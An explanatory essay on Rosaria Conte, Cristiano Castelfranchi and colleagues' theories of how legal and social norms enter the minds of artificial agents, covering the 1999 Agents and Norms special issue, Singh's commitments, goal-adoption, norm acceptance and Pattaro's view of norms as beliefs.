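# Rosaria Conte on legal norms in the minds of artificial agents: "Agents and Norms" and "The Mental Path of Norms"

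## What gap did Conte, Falcone and Sartor see, and how did the special issue try to fill it?

Rosaria Conte was an Italian cognitive scientist who studied how norms come to influence what people and computer programs do. Conte, Falcone and Sartor (1999) introduced a special issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law* with *Agents and Norms*, subtitled "How to fill the gap?" The gap was between two groups of researchers who both worked on norms but treated them very differently. Rino Falcone, a colleague of Conte's at a research institute in Rome, is known for work on trust between agents. Giovanni Sartor is a legal theorist who later argued, in *Cognitive automata and the law*, that it makes sense to attribute cognitive states to software, and that these states matter in law when users let a program make choices for them.

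In this literature, a norm is a standard for what a class of agents must, must not or may do, and a legal norm is one that belongs to a legal system. An autonomous agent is a person or program that acts on its own goals and adopts a new goal only for its own reasons. A multi-agent system is a group of agents, often built by designers who have never met. One example is an online market where one firm's buying program deals with another firm's selling program.

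Deontic logic and the BDI architecture come up throughout. Deontic logic is the formal logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. It adds operators such as "it is obligatory that" to ordinary logic, and it is useful because "it is obligatory that the car is on the right" can be true while the car is on the left. The BDI architecture designs an agent around beliefs, desires and intentions. The program stores a description of the world (beliefs) and a set of preferred outcomes (desires), then selects some of those outcomes to pursue (intentions), which determine its actions. The basic design has no separate component for norms.

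### One traffic rule in two traditions

Researchers in AI and law build programs that represent legal rules and reason about cases. Given the rule that drivers keep to the right, the exception for overtaking and the facts of a collision, such a program can work out whether the driver broke the rule and what follows for liability. But it hardly represents the driver as a decision-maker, and it leaves out how people learn of the rule and why someone in a hurry on an empty road at night would follow it.

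The same rule appears in *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995), which became a standard reference in multi-agent research. Shoham and Tennenholtz had in mind a building at Stanford with a hundred or so mobile robots, each programmed by a different member of the department. No single programmer could plan for all of them, and robots that negotiated at every encounter would do little else. If every robot keeps to the right, there are no head-on collisions and nothing to negotiate.

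In their formal model, a norm is a restriction on action. A constraint is a pair (a, φ), where a is an action and φ describes the states in which the law prohibits it. A social law is a set of such pairs, with at most one for each action. The transition function T(s, a, sl) gives the states an agent may end up in if it takes action a in state s under social law sl. A stricter law narrows the possible outcomes because it rules out some of what the other agents might do. It also leaves each agent fewer actions to plan with, and a good law balances the two effects.

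Shoham and Tennenholtz calculated this for robots on a grid of n by n points. One law makes every robot follow the same fixed path through the entire grid. This prevents collisions, but a robot may need on the order of n² steps to reach a neighbouring point. A subtler law lays a coarser grid of one-way lanes over the first and relies on robots that can sense their immediate neighbours. If there are few robots relative to the size of the grid, a trip that would take a lone robot t steps then takes about t + 2n, so a trip of n steps takes roughly three times as long. These engineering results depend on every programmer obeying the law and being able to count on the others to obey it.

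That condition is built into the mathematics. When the law forbids an action in a given state, T returns the empty set, so there is no next state. The model therefore cannot represent a robot that breaks the law by moving on the left side of the path, and one cannot ask what the other robots should do about it, or whether it had a good reason, such as a broken-down robot in its lane. Tennenholtz (1998) later studied stable laws, meaning laws that are irrational to break. Stability gives robots a motive for keeping to the right, but the law itself is still a reduced set of allowed actions.

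Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, put the objection in terms of hard and soft constraints. Agents can break norms, so norms are soft constraints, and a system that contains them needs some way to detect violations and respond to them. Permissions are also hard to treat as constraints. A prohibition is easy to express as one, but a permission to overtake or to open a file does not seem to constrain anybody. For these reasons they recommend deontic logic as the language for norms, though they concede that it does not explain how norms relate to the cognitive abilities of agents.

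According to Boella and colleagues, the 1999 introduction argued that legal theory and deontic logic supply a theory of how autonomous agents interact under norms, but lack a model that integrates the theory's various social and normative concepts. In multi-agent research, it identified three problems to solve: how agents can acquire norms, how they can violate them, and how they can be autonomous. The keep-right robots show how these problems are connected. Such a robot never acquires the rule, because a programmer decided on its behalf to obey it. It also cannot violate the rule and has practically no autonomy in following it.

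### What the contributors proposed

The March 1999 issue has six papers after the introduction, according to the contents list in *Artificial Intelligence and Law, Volume 7* on dblp, an online computer science bibliography. The papers do not share a formalism, and some move much further than others from the keep-right robots.

Magnus Boman's paper on norms in artificial decision making stays closest to them. Boman's agents consult a separate decision module, which evaluates the available actions using vague and imprecise information. Norms act as global constraints on that evaluation, so the module never recommends an action that violates one. Unlike a robot on a grid, an agent here weighs risks and probabilities. But Boman assumes that agents follow the advice they get, so again they never violate a norm.

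Leendert van der Torre and Yao-Hua Tan made violation central. *Diagnosis and decision making in normative reasoning* (van der Torre and Tan, 1999) distinguishes two uses of norms. A traffic court looks back with incomplete knowledge of what happened and sorts the possibilities into violations and non-violations, which is the task of a theory of diagnosis. A driver at a junction looks ahead and sorts the outcomes of possible choices into fulfilled and unfulfilled goals, which is the task of decision theory. The paper formalises both in a single framework and also as extensions of a deontic logic built on preferences. *The role of diagnosis and decision theory in normative reasoning* (van der Torre, Ramos and colleagues, 1997) had already described diagnosis and decision as reasoning "with" norms, and deontic logic as reasoning "about" them. The distinction fits the gap rather well, because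 a driver who knows from deontic logic that one obligation follows from another still has to decide what to do.

Frank Dignum's *Autonomous agents with norms* (1999) came closer to a design for the driver. It sorts norms into a private level, a contract level and a convention level, and sketches a BDI-based agent architecture that takes them into account. Keeping to the right would presumably belong to the convention level, and a promise to deliver goods to the contract level. Dignum represents the norms in deontic logic and explains where some of them come from using speech act theory, which treats utterances such as promises and orders as actions with effects. This at least partly answers the question of how agents acquire norms, since an agent can come under a new norm because of what somebody said, without a programmer adding it.

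Christen Krogh and Henning Herrestad drew on the legal theory of Wesley Newcomb Hohfeld, an early twentieth-century American jurist. Hohfeld held that lawyers used the word "right" for several different relations between two parties, and he separated them. To see the differences, suppose a bookshop's purchasing program orders forty atlases from a wholesaler's sales program.

- The bookshop has a *claim* to the atlases, and the wholesaler has the matching *duty* to deliver them.
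- The bookshop has a *privilege* to resell them at any price, because it has no duty to the wholesaler to refrain.
- If the terms let the bookshop call off the order within three days, it has a *power*: by sending one message it changes the wholesaler's legal position.
- After the three days the wholesaler has an *immunity* against that change.

Krogh and Herrestad applied deontic logic and normative reasoning to the languages people use to program agents and agents use to communicate, with examples from electronic commerce and software for cooperative work. Hohfeld's analysis adds direction to ordinary deontic logic by specifying who owes a duty to whom. "It ought to be that forty atlases arrive" leaves open who must see to it and who may complain if they do not. Markovich (2019), in *Understanding Hohfeld and Formalizing Legal Rights*, calls the analysis fundamental to two fields, AI and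 law and normative multi-agent systems, but adds that its formalisation remains in various ways unresolved a century later.

### Singh's commitments

Munindar Singh, a computer scientist in North Carolina, made the most ambitious attempt to integrate the scattered concepts. In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh (1999) builds nearly everything from one relation, C(x, y, G, p), which means that agent x, the debtor, has a commitment to agent y, the creditor, to bring about the condition p. G is the context group, to which both agents belong. Its norms apply to the commitment, and debtor and creditor can appeal to it when they disagree. A group also counts as an agent, so it can be a debtor or a creditor.

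Six operations change a commitment over its life.

| Operation | Effect | Who performs it |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Brings the commitment into being | Typically the debtor, by taking on a role or following a policy |
| Discharge | Satisfies it | The debtor, through the actions that make p true |
| Cancel | Revokes it | The debtor, within the group's policies |
| Release | Ends it without success or failure | The creditor or the group |
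| Delegate | Makes another agent the debtor | The new debtor or the group |
| Assign | Makes another agent the creditor | The present creditor, if authorised, or the group |

In the atlas example, the two programs might trade on an online market whose rules their owners accepted on joining. When the wholesaler's program accepts the order, it creates the commitment C(wholesaler, bookshop, market, the atlases arrive). The bookshop's side of the bargain is conditional, so Singh would represent it as a higher-order commitment, meaning one whose condition mentions another commitment. The bookshop commits itself to create, once the atlases arrive, a commitment to pay the wholesaler €800. If the atlases arrive and the bookshop pays, both parties have discharged their commitments.

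The other operations, which have no counterpart for a robot under the keep-right law, cover what can happen instead. If a customer drops out and the bookshop no longer needs the atlases, it can release the wholesaler. If the wholesaler runs short, a distributor can replace it as debtor, but the wholesaler cannot delegate the commitment without an act of the distributor or the market. After delivery, the wholesaler can sell its claim to the €800 to a bank, which becomes the creditor by assignment if the market's rules authorise that. If a flood ruins the stock and the wholesaler wants to cancel, the market's cancellation policy determines whether it may, and might require it to take on a new commitment to compensate the bookshop. Singh wanted commitments to be revocable, and treated the terms for revoking them as no less important than the terms for satisfying them.

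"Ought" is then a special case of commitment. To say that x ought to bring about p in group G is to say that x belongs to G and that C(x, G, G, p) holds with the cancellation policy set to "false". The group is both creditor and context, and the debtor cannot cancel. Suppose the market forbids its members to sell counterfeits. The wholesaler cannot withdraw from this commitment, delegate it or assign it. A bookshop happy to buy counterfeits cannot release the wholesaler either, because the market is the creditor and only it can grant an exception. The traffic rule takes the same form, with road users as the group. A driver on the left has an undischarged commitment, which is a state that can be described, and the group can release ambulances. Singh objects to the traditional "ought" of deontic logic because it names no group, so nobody has the standing to release anyone.

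Hohfeld's relations can be defined in the same way. A claim of x against y is C(y, x, G, p), the commitment seen from the creditor's side. A privilege to do something is the absence of a claim that one refrain from it. x has a power over y when the group is committed to changing y's legal relations in a certain way if x asks it to. On this analysis, when the bookshop cancels its order within the three days, it asks the market to change what the wholesaler owes, and the market has already committed itself to agreeing. Sileno, Boer and van Engers reached a similar view when they modelled a simple sale as a network of states and events. They argue that Hohfeld's concepts implicitly refer to a collective entity to which both parties believe they belong, or others believe they do.

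Some of the unification is less tidy than it looks. Singh says that a society's norms are its higher-order commitments, meaning commitments about other commitments. The condition "the car is on the right" mentions no commitment, so by that statement the traffic rule would be an "ought" but not a norm, which Singh can hardly have intended. Singh also leaves out time for simplicity and gives no formal semantics. If the atlases are due on Friday, the notation cannot express the difference, crucial to a court, between a wholesaler who has not yet delivered on Thursday and one who has still not delivered on Monday.

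### The state of the world and the state of the mind

Singh assumes that one must judge a commitment by the state of the world, not by what is in any agent's mind, unless the commitment is itself about a mental state. For example, a commitment to make the sky look green to the creditor, unlike a commitment to make it green, can be judged only by the creditor's perception. The commitment in the sale is judged by whether the atlases arrived, regardless of whether the wholesaler's program meant to send them.

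Cristiano Castelfranchi, Conte's long-standing collaborator, had a paper in the same issue on the mental attitudes that norms prescribe. Singh disputes an earlier Castelfranchi paper, from 1995, whose account of social commitment requires much more of the parties. As Singh reports it, the creditor must have the promised outcome as a goal, debtor and creditor must both know this of each other, and the creditor must commit to accepting the debtor's commitment. Singh doubts that this chain of commitments ever ends. A counterexample is a professor who offers a student a research assistantship. The professor is committed once the letter is in the post, even though the student has not read it and may not want the job. Herrestad and Krogh had likewise required, in earlier work, that the creditor prefer the outcome. Singh thinks this confuses what a commitment is with the circumstances in which people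 bother to make one. For example, a bookshop that no longer wants the atlases it was promised still has a claim to them until it releases the wholesaler.

As a point about contracts, this seems right. If settling a dispute required establishing what each trading program believed and wanted, few disputes would be settled, and the programs' owners might not allow the inspection. But the point does not address Castelfranchi and Conte's question. If the atlases never come, Singh's account correctly classifies the case as a commitment that was not discharged, cancelled or released. It cannot distinguish between a wholesaler's program that lost the order, one that never recognised its reply as binding, and one that compared the penalty with a better offer and sold the atlases elsewhere. Anyone repairing the program or deciding whether to trade with it again needs to know which of these happened.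 Singh's agents "normally" act on their commitments, and Singh acknowledges leaving the connection between commitment and rationality unexplored.

Singh and Castelfranchi were largely answering different questions, and they agreed on more than their quarrel suggests. Singh cites Castelfranchi in support of judging commitments in the world, and credits him with the view that social concepts do not in general reduce to mental ones. But they disagree about habits. Singh allows for implicit commitments that no agent represents or reasons about, such as the commitment not to push into a queue at a bus stop. Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing “Norms”. Norm Internalization and Processing*, denies that this is enough. He argues that agents must recognise a norm as a norm, and that routines and habits alone cannot implement it. On that view, a robot that keeps right because its program contains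 no other option is not following a norm.

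## How does a norm come to guide an agent that has its own goals?

An agent that can go left or right has to decide whether to keep right, unlike a robot that cannot go left, and this raises the question of how the rule enters the agent's decision. Conte and Castelfranchi began working on this question in the early 1990s. They complained that research on agents treated norms as mere conventions, regularities that people keep up because everyone expects them, and overlooked the request behind a norm, made by somebody who wants others to observe it. *Autonomous Norm Acceptance*, a paper they presented with Frank Dignum in 1998, describes the steps from request to act.

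Castelfranchi restated those steps in 2013. The agent recognises a norm and can distinguish it from what is not one. It judges whether the norm concerns it, accepts the norm by forming a corresponding goal, and then decides whether to comply. A full member of a society can also pass the norm on to others and react to how they behave.

For example, a delivery agent might be a program that steers an electric van through a city, with the goal of delivering parcels quickly. On the way to a customer, it reaches a street that would be a short cut but has a no-entry sign, and its goal includes nothing about signs.

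### From a sign to a belief

The agent first has to recognize the sign as a norm. A handwritten note from a resident who dislikes traffic would be a personal request, and a barrier put up by a gang would be an abuse. For Castelfranchi, a norm is impersonal for both the issuer and the addressee. A police officer who stops a car does not act in her own name, and she addresses the driver as a member of the class of drivers in the same conditions. Uniforms, official symbols and documents exist partly to make this visible. Children encounter the shift from personal to impersonal when their parents go from saying "I don't want you to say dirty words" to "One should not say dirty words".

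Recognising a norm includes acknowledging the authority behind it, here the city's authority to close a street, but it does not include obeying the norm. A driver who knows what the sign means and ignores it has still recognised the norm. In Castelfranchi's view, an agent can only really violate a norm that it has recognised.

The second belief is that the norm applies to the agent itself. If the ban covers only vehicles above 3.5 tonnes and the van weighs one tonne, the agent can drive on without violating it. An agent that misses the sign or misjudges the van's weight class may fail to form one of these beliefs and break the ban without intending to.

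If the agent gets both right, it has a complete normative belief but still no reason to turn round, because it has only learned one more fact about the world, namely what the city demands. Castelfranchi thinks the BDI architecture has trouble here. In BDI, an agent's goals start out as its own desires, so a norm can only remove some options or make them less attractive. But duties come from outside, and many give people goals they would never have had otherwise. Hardly anyone would think of filling in a tax return if no authority asked for one. An agent that can follow norms therefore needs a way to import goals.

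### Taking over someone else's goal

Conte and Castelfranchi's name for this is goal-adoption. Castelfranchi defines it in one line:

Goal-adopt(x, y, p) = R-Goal(x, p, Bel(x, Goal(y, p)))

In words, agent x adopts the goal p from agent y if x has p as a goal because x believes that y has it. The R marks a goal that depends on a belief and lasts only as long as the belief does. Someone who waters a neighbour's plants because the neighbour wants them kept alive has adopted the neighbour's goal, and will stop watering if the neighbour rings to say the plants can die.

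Castelfranchi notices that the formula is too broad. It covers a man who starts wanting a football team to win because his friend wants it, although he is imitating his friend and not doing anything for him. The suggested repair changes the content of x's goal from p to "y obtains p", which means that p comes true and y knows it. This excludes the new football fan, who just wants the team to win, but still covers someone who waters a neighbour's plants because he wants the neighbour to have living plants.

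People adopt each other's goals from different motives. The altruistic motive, which Castelfranchi considers rare, is to help the other person without seeking any further advantage. The instrumental motive is familiar from trade, and he quotes Adam Smith on the butcher and the baker, who provide dinner out of regard for their own interest. In the cooperative case, both parties need each other to reach the same goal, like two people carrying a piano up a staircase. Each of them gains, as in trade, but the incentives to cheat are different, because a baker may profit from selling an underweight loaf at full price, while a carrier who lets go of the piano defeats his own purpose.

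x can adopt y's goal without being asked, even if y doesn't know about the help or doesn't want it. Goal-adhesion is the stronger relation in which y also wants x to adopt the goal, x knows this, and x adopts it at least partly for that reason. Granting a favour, carrying out an order and obeying a norm are all adhesion. Castelfranchi stresses that, with a norm, refusing to act does not cancel the duty. A driver who decides not to follow a traffic sign is still under the ban, whereas someone who declines to do a favour owes nothing.

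The city that put up the sign has never heard of this particular van, so its goal cannot be about the van. For such cases Castelfranchi gives a generalised form, in which the belief behind the adoption is:

Bel(x, Goal(y, for every z in C: Does(z, A)))

Agent x believes that y wants every member of the class C to do A. In the illustration, y is the city, C is the class of motor vehicles and A is staying out of the street. If x also believes that it belongs to C, it can apply the general demand to itself and form the normative goal Does(x, A). Forming that goal is called norm acceptance in this literature. An agent could hold both beliefs without forming the goal, since the goal does not follow from them logically. It also needs a motive, either of the kinds just described or the special one discussed below. In *The Mental Path of Norms*, Conte and Castelfranchi (2006) reopened the subject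 of acceptance, among other points, after reading the legal philosopher Enrico Pattaro.

An agent that adopts the whole demand in its generalised form, not only its own share, has the goal that every z in C does A. Castelfranchi uses this to explain why a driver waiting in a traffic jam is indignant, not merely surprised, when another car passes on the hard shoulder. The waiting driver has accepted a delay to obey the rule and wants the others to do the same. Ordinary subjects of a norm thus come to monitor compliance with it and repeat it to others, without any official appointing them.

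### Does the motive matter?

In the 1999 special issue, Castelfranchi went further, claiming that a norm prescribes a motive as well as an act. The clearest example in the 2013 restatement is a general's order. A soldier should carry it out because it is an order from the right person. If he does so out of friendship, for money, or because he happens to agree with the plan, he has done what was ordered without obeying the general.

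A longer example, which Castelfranchi traces to a 2003 paper, takes place on a bus. A pregnant woman wants a seat that another passenger occupies. No official rule gives it to her, but she thinks she has a right to it. If the passenger gets off at his stop, she can sit down, but he has not acknowledged any right. The same is true if he gives up the seat out of pity, or because she threatens him or offers him two dollars. She wants his reason for standing up to be that he believes she is entitled to the seat.

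Castelfranchi argues that a passenger's motive for giving up his seat to a woman changes what the two owe each other afterwards. If he stands out of pity, he places her below him, and if he stands out of generosity, she is in his debt. If he stands because he recognises her right to the seat, she owes him nothing, and he would have wronged her by staying seated. The motive also affects how readily he will stand next time, since a passenger who stood for two dollars may well want two dollars again.

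The example is more persuasive about rights between people, where acknowledgement is a large part of what the claimant wants, than about law. Castelfranchi writes that accidental conformity does not satisfy a norm, yet a driver who stays under the speed limit only because the car is too old to exceed it has broken no law, and no court will ask about the driver's attitude. Tax offices also accept payments made out of fear. Castelfranchi partly allows for this by calling obedience from respect for authority the ideal case and obedience from fear of sanctions "sub-ideal". His claim is perhaps best read as being about what lawmakers hope to achieve and which kind of compliance will last when nobody is looking.

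An agent can obey simply because an authority says so and still be autonomous, because respect for authority can itself be one of the agent's goals, held for its own sake. Turning away from the closed street then serves a goal the agent already has, even if the agent gains nothing else.

The agent does not need to know the lawmaker's purpose to follow a norm. Castelfranchi compares citizens with a child who brushes his teeth to obey his mother and make her happy, knowing nothing about the decay she wants to prevent. On this view, governments mostly treat citizens the same way, asking them to obey whether or not they understand what a rule is for. Castelfranchi doubts that any society could do without this, because no individual can follow the reasons for every public decision. He concedes that the obedient subject therefore cannot tell whether a rule serves the common good or the interests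 of those who made it. These are his own conclusions from 2013 and should not be read back into his joint work with Conte. The delivery agent can respect the sign without knowing whether the street is closed for schoolchildren or for a weak bridge, but knowing the reason would help a good deal in an emergency.

### Accepting a norm and then breaking it

A normative goal has to compete with an agent's other goals before it becomes an intention, so an agent may accept a norm and still deliberately violate it. Programmers have found it useful to distinguish accepting a norm from following it. *Emergence of Social Norms in Generative Agent Societies* (2024), a simulation with agents built on language models, counts the agents that have accepted a standard separately from those whose plans and actions follow it.

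Castelfranchi lists the grounds on which an agent may drop a normative goal. The most common is presumably conflict with another of its goals, as when the delivery agent is running late. The outcome then depends on the probability and size of the punishment, the value the agent places on respecting the norm, the feelings that go with violating it, and the other bad consequences of a violation. A second ground is conflict with another norm that the agent has accepted, such as a contract that promises delivery by noon. The third is irrelevance, where the agent no longer believes that it belongs to the class the norm addresses. This follows from the formula for goal-adoption, because the goal rested on that belief. When the agent learns that electric vans are exempt, it drops the goal. The last ground is material impossibility. If the van is already in the street when the ban takes effect and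 a lorry blocks the way out, the agent cannot comply even if it wants to.

An agent may firmly intend to comply with a norm and still violate it. If its van skids on ice past the sign and into the street, the agent has violated the ban without deciding to.

Castelfranchi's sequence is awkward because the agent adopts the normative goal before considering its motives for obeying, yet adoption was supposed to require a motive. The natural reading is that motives matter at both stages. The agent needs some motive to form the goal at all, and the strength of all its motives then determines whether the goal prevails.

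### The closed street in numbers

The figures in this illustration are invented and share the same unit. The agent gains 10 by entering the street instead of going round. The fine is 30 and the chance of detection is 20%, so the expected fine is 0.2 × 30 = 6.

An agent that weighs only the fine values entering at 10 − 6 = 4, so it drives in. It doesn't need the concept of a ban, because a toll of 6 would have the same effect on it. A second agent also gives a weight w to respecting the norm and subtracts it whenever it considers a violation, so entering is worth 4 − w. It enters if w is below 4, is indifferent if w is 4, and stays out if w is above 4.

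The switching point depends on the chance of detection, q. The agent stays out when w is greater than 10 − 30q. The table gives the value of entering for three agents as enforcement weakens.

| Weight on the norm | 20% chance of detection | 10% chance | No chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4: enters | 7: enters | 10: enters |
| 5 | −1: stays out | 2: enters | 5: enters |
| 12 | −8: stays out | −5: stays out | −2: stays out |

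The agent in the middle row is probably the most like a human driver. Its respect for the norm is not enough to keep it out of an unwatched street, and the fine alone would not be enough either, but the two together are. An observer who saw it turn away from the sign could not distinguish it from the agent in the bottom row until the city cut back on cameras.

Behaviour can also mislead in the other direction. If the short cut is worth only 5, the first agent stays out because 5 − 6 = −1. It conforms even though the norm has no weight in its decision. If the van carries urgent medicine and the short cut is worth 25, even the agent with a weight of 12 enters, because 25 − 6 − 12 = 7. This agent still remembers and accepts the ban, but a more important goal outweighs its normative goal.

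Designers have built agents of both sorts. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) describes a "norm-aware" agent that chooses whether to comply based on how well the norm fits its goals, the penalty and the likelihood of enforcement. This is close to the top row of the table. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a review of designs for normative agents, describes one by Cardoso and Oliveira in which agents sign contracts and differ in "social awareness". Agents with more of it are presumably more willing to meet an obligation that brings them no personal advantage, which is similar to how w works here.

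But w combines two things that Castelfranchi lists separately, the value of respecting the city's authority and the discomfort of breaking a rule. It also puts the norm on the same scale as money, which he rejects as part of his dispute with incentive theories. The sum also leaves out the earlier steps in which the agent decides whether the norm is real and whether it applies. An agent that took the sign for a prank, or thought that electric vans were exempt, would have nothing to subtract, however much it respected traffic law in general.

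### Stopping at a red light

Drivers do not go through all this at every junction. Castelfranchi agrees that obedience can become a habit, which he writes as a simple condition-action rule, such as braking when the light is red. Norms produce regular behaviour in regular situations, and deliberation wastes time when the situation and the right response are always the same. Once braking is a habit, the driver does it without calling up the belief that crossing is prohibited or making a decision.

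Castelfranchi distinguishes the driver's routine from the keep-right robot's, though both go straight from condition to action. The driver's routine is a shortcut past a longer path that usually came first and remains available. Suppose a driver is waiting at a red light when an ambulance comes up behind, with its siren on and no room to pass. The driver now thinks about the light explicitly, perhaps for the first time in weeks: it is red, crossing is prohibited, and in this case it is better to cross. The normative belief and the decision return, which can't happen in the robot because it never had either.

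Conte, Andrighetto and Campennì (2010) take a similar view in *Internalizing Norms*. They want a model in which agents can come to conform automatically but can still "retrieve full control" over their conformity, and they treat this autonomy as what separates an internalised norm from other robust habits. They define internalisation more broadly than habit, as a mental process that takes in norms and produces new goals of the agent's own, at several depths. To test the idea, they proposed adapting existing agent designs such as EMIL-A, whose agents recognise norms and decide whether to comply.

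Some norms do not easily become automatic. According to Castelfranchi, stopping at a police officer's signal takes some attention, and paying taxes or a fine takes conscious thought about what one owes. Learning can also go from habit to understanding. A small child may stop at the kerb by imitation for a year or two before understanding that there is a rule, and on this account the child only then begins to follow it. Other road users only need the child to stop, and Castelfranchi accepts that social order depends on people behaving as if they remembered the norm. He does not explain how an agent acting from habit recognizes a siren as a reason to start thinking again, so anyone building such an agent has to work that out.

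## What did Conte and Castelfranchi take from legal philosophy?

Legal philosophers have argued for more than a century about what an agent believes in when it believes that a norm exists. Conte and Castelfranchi joined the argument in 2006 with *The Mental Path of Norms*, a response to the Italian legal philosopher Enrico Pattaro. Pattaro's *The Law and the Right* had come out in 2005 (paperback 2007) as the first volume of *A Treatise of Legal Philosophy and General Jurisprudence*. The response appeared in a new section of the journal *Ratio Juris* that Pattaro edited. He knew their work too, since a late section of his book is headed "Cognitive and Social Action", the title of a book that Conte and Castelfranchi published in 1995.

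### Norms as beliefs

Pattaro holds that binding norms are beliefs and that these beliefs motivate behaviour. In *Validity, Norms as Beliefs, and Their Efficaciousness* (2015), he defines a norm as the belief that people must perform a certain type of action whenever a certain type of circumstance validly occurs. In the rule that doctors keep their patients' secrets, the type of circumstance is a consultation and the type of action is keeping quiet about what the patient said. An appointment at the surgery is a valid instance of a consultation, but a chat with a doctor at a party is not. The norm itself is somebody's belief that doctors must keep quiet, so it exists only in a mind, and no statute or professional code can take its place.

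Pattaro separates believing in a norm from having a duty under it. A norm is in force in a person only when the person both believes in it and has a duty under it. He also distinguishes an effective norm, which people comply with for any motive, from an efficacious one, which they comply with because they believe in it. Four people illustrate the differences.

| Person | Believes in the norm | Has the duty | Status of the norm |
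|---|---|---|---|
| A patient who thinks doctors must keep secrets | Yes | No | Exists in her mind, but not in force in her |
| A doctor who keeps quiet because she must | Yes | Yes | In force and efficacious |
| A doctor who believes in the duty but keeps quiet only for fear of a lawsuit | Yes | Yes | In force, effective but not efficacious |
| A doctor who thinks the rule is nonsense and keeps quiet for fear of a lawsuit | No | Yes | Not in force in him, only effective |

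To explain how such a belief moves people, Pattaro compares norms with compulsive neuroses, and he hopes that research on obsessive-compulsive disorder will help explain them. He draws on the Scandinavian legal realists Axel Hägerström and Karl Olivecrona, and on H. L. A. Hart's *The Concept of Law* (1961). Hart had described chess players who regard a way of moving the queen as a standard for everyone who plays, and who criticise anyone who departs from it. Catania (2009), in *La norma è una credenza?* ("Is the norm a belief?"), finds it forced to count Hart among the psychological realists, because such attitudes can hardly be reduced to inner experiences. Rodriguez-Blanco (2009), in a review also titled *The Law and The Right*, challenges the empirical conception of human agency behind Pattaro's theory.

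That last criticism touches Conte and Castelfranchi as well. Their autonomous agents act on reasons, and a compulsion does not wait for any.

### Autonomy, acceptance and goals

In the abstract of the 2006 paper, Conte and Castelfranchi list three issues that arose from reading Pattaro: normative autonomy, norm acceptance, and the interplay between norms and goals. They also say they will reconsider the main properties of normative beliefs. They keep their earlier view that norms are "two-fold objects", with a mental and a social side, through which individual minds and society affect each other. The abstract doesn't give their conclusions, but Castelfranchi's 2013 restatement, which cites the paper, is a guide to his own.

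Conte and Castelfranchi differ from Pattaro on acceptance largely because they mean something different by "belief". In *The dialectic of real and ideal in the phenomenology of the normative*, Di Lucia and Passerini Glazel (2026) recall the Czech legal philosopher Ota Weinberger's distinction between experiencing an obligation and merely knowing that one is valid for some group. The phenomenologist Adolf Reinach similarly contrasted "cold knowing" with feeling oneself bound. For Pattaro, someone who believes in a norm feels bound by it, so the belief already includes the motive. Conte and Castelfranchi's normative belief is closer to Reinach's cold knowing. The doctor who thinks confidentiality is nonsense still knows that the norm exists and covers him, so they need acceptance as a separate step.

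Castelfranchi's view of autonomy is closer to Pattaro's than one might expect. He thinks a duty feels constrictive and focuses the agent on avoiding something, even when the norm requires a positive act. But he also thinks a norm presupposes that the agent can violate it. The agent feels real pressure but still decides whether to comply, which is hard to reconcile with a neurosis.

On goals, he describes norms as artefacts that people use to regulate the conduct of others by changing what they want. A technical "ought" depends on a person's own plan. For example, someone who wants tea ought to boil water, but not if she would rather have juice. The "ought" that a norm creates, such as the doctor's duty, does not depend on such a plan.

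The two theories differ most clearly on the role of the people who make norms. Catania objects that Pattaro treats these people as marginal and those who believe in the norms as central. Castelfranchi assigns separate roles, each with its own mental attitudes, to the subject of a norm, the watcher and the issuer. The two theories agree on motives, but Castelfranchi probably did not borrow this view from Pattaro. His claim that a norm prescribes a motive is close to the distinction between efficacious and merely effective norms, but it dates from 1999, six years before Pattaro's volume.

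### Commands without a commander

In a 1999 paper, Conte and Castelfranchi contrasted researchers who saw norms as conventions with the legal philosophers Kelsen, Hart and Alf Ross, who saw them as prescriptions. They tried to connect the two views by treating norms as objects in the mind. The other half of the 2006 paper concerns the social side. According to its abstract, they now looked for a connection outside the mind too, and took steps towards defining "external (i.e., impersonal) commands" as a dimension on which both norms and conventions lie.

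The change from the prince's thugs to policemen illustrates how a command becomes impersonal. Castelfranchi calls this change a fundamental evolution, though he sees something hypocritical in it. A policeman still acts for an authority, but in an office where everyone washes their own cup, nobody ever gave an order. A newcomer who leaves a dirty cup in the sink may still take the silence that follows as a demand.

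Conte and Castelfranchi also discuss how the notion applies to norm innovation, the rise of new norms, and the office example suggests how it might. Suppose washing the cups began as a habit. The newcomer mistakes the habit for a rule, washes up conspicuously and frowns at a colleague who doesn't. The colleague infers that there must be a rule, and after this happens a few times, there is one. *Norm Compliance. The Prescriptive Power of Normative Actions*, a later analysis of how minds represent norms, draws attention to this overlooked power of normative acts to communicate. If a norm required an issuer with a will, it would be hard to say when this one began.

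### Are conventions norms at all?

Southwood and Eriksson (2011), in *Norms and Conventions*, argue that norms and conventions differ in kind. They start from David Lewis's account that a convention is a regularity that solves a recurring coordination problem. People conform because they expect others to, and they want to conform if others do. Lewis added that any convention is also a socially enforced norm. As a counterexample, Southwood and Eriksson describe some friends who meet for lunch every Friday at noon at Imelda's Inn, though another place or time would have done as well. The friends all loathe binding arrangements, and none of them would enjoy the lunch if anyone felt required to come. Their lunch meets Lewis's conditions for a convention, but it would not survive becoming a norm.

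Southwood and Eriksson's second example is the reverse, a norm without the regular behaviour that a convention needs. Their imagined Moldovans generally accept that one must not urinate in public swimming pools. They disapprove of offenders and feel guilty when they offend, and everybody knows this, yet they may still do it all the time. Southwood and Eriksson reject the objection that the real norm is to disapprove of offenders, which people do obey, because the Moldovans mainly object to the urinating. They conclude that conventions serve to coordinate people, and norms mainly to make them accountable to one another.

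The swimming pool example fits Conte and Castelfranchi's view rather well, because it locates the norm in attitudes and not in behaviour. The lunch example is harder to reconcile with it. If conventions lie on a dimension of impersonal commands, the Friday convention must lie at zero, because nobody commands anything, even impersonally. A scale can have a zero, but this one would then measure how much of a demand people attach to a regularity, without explaining what makes the regularity a convention.

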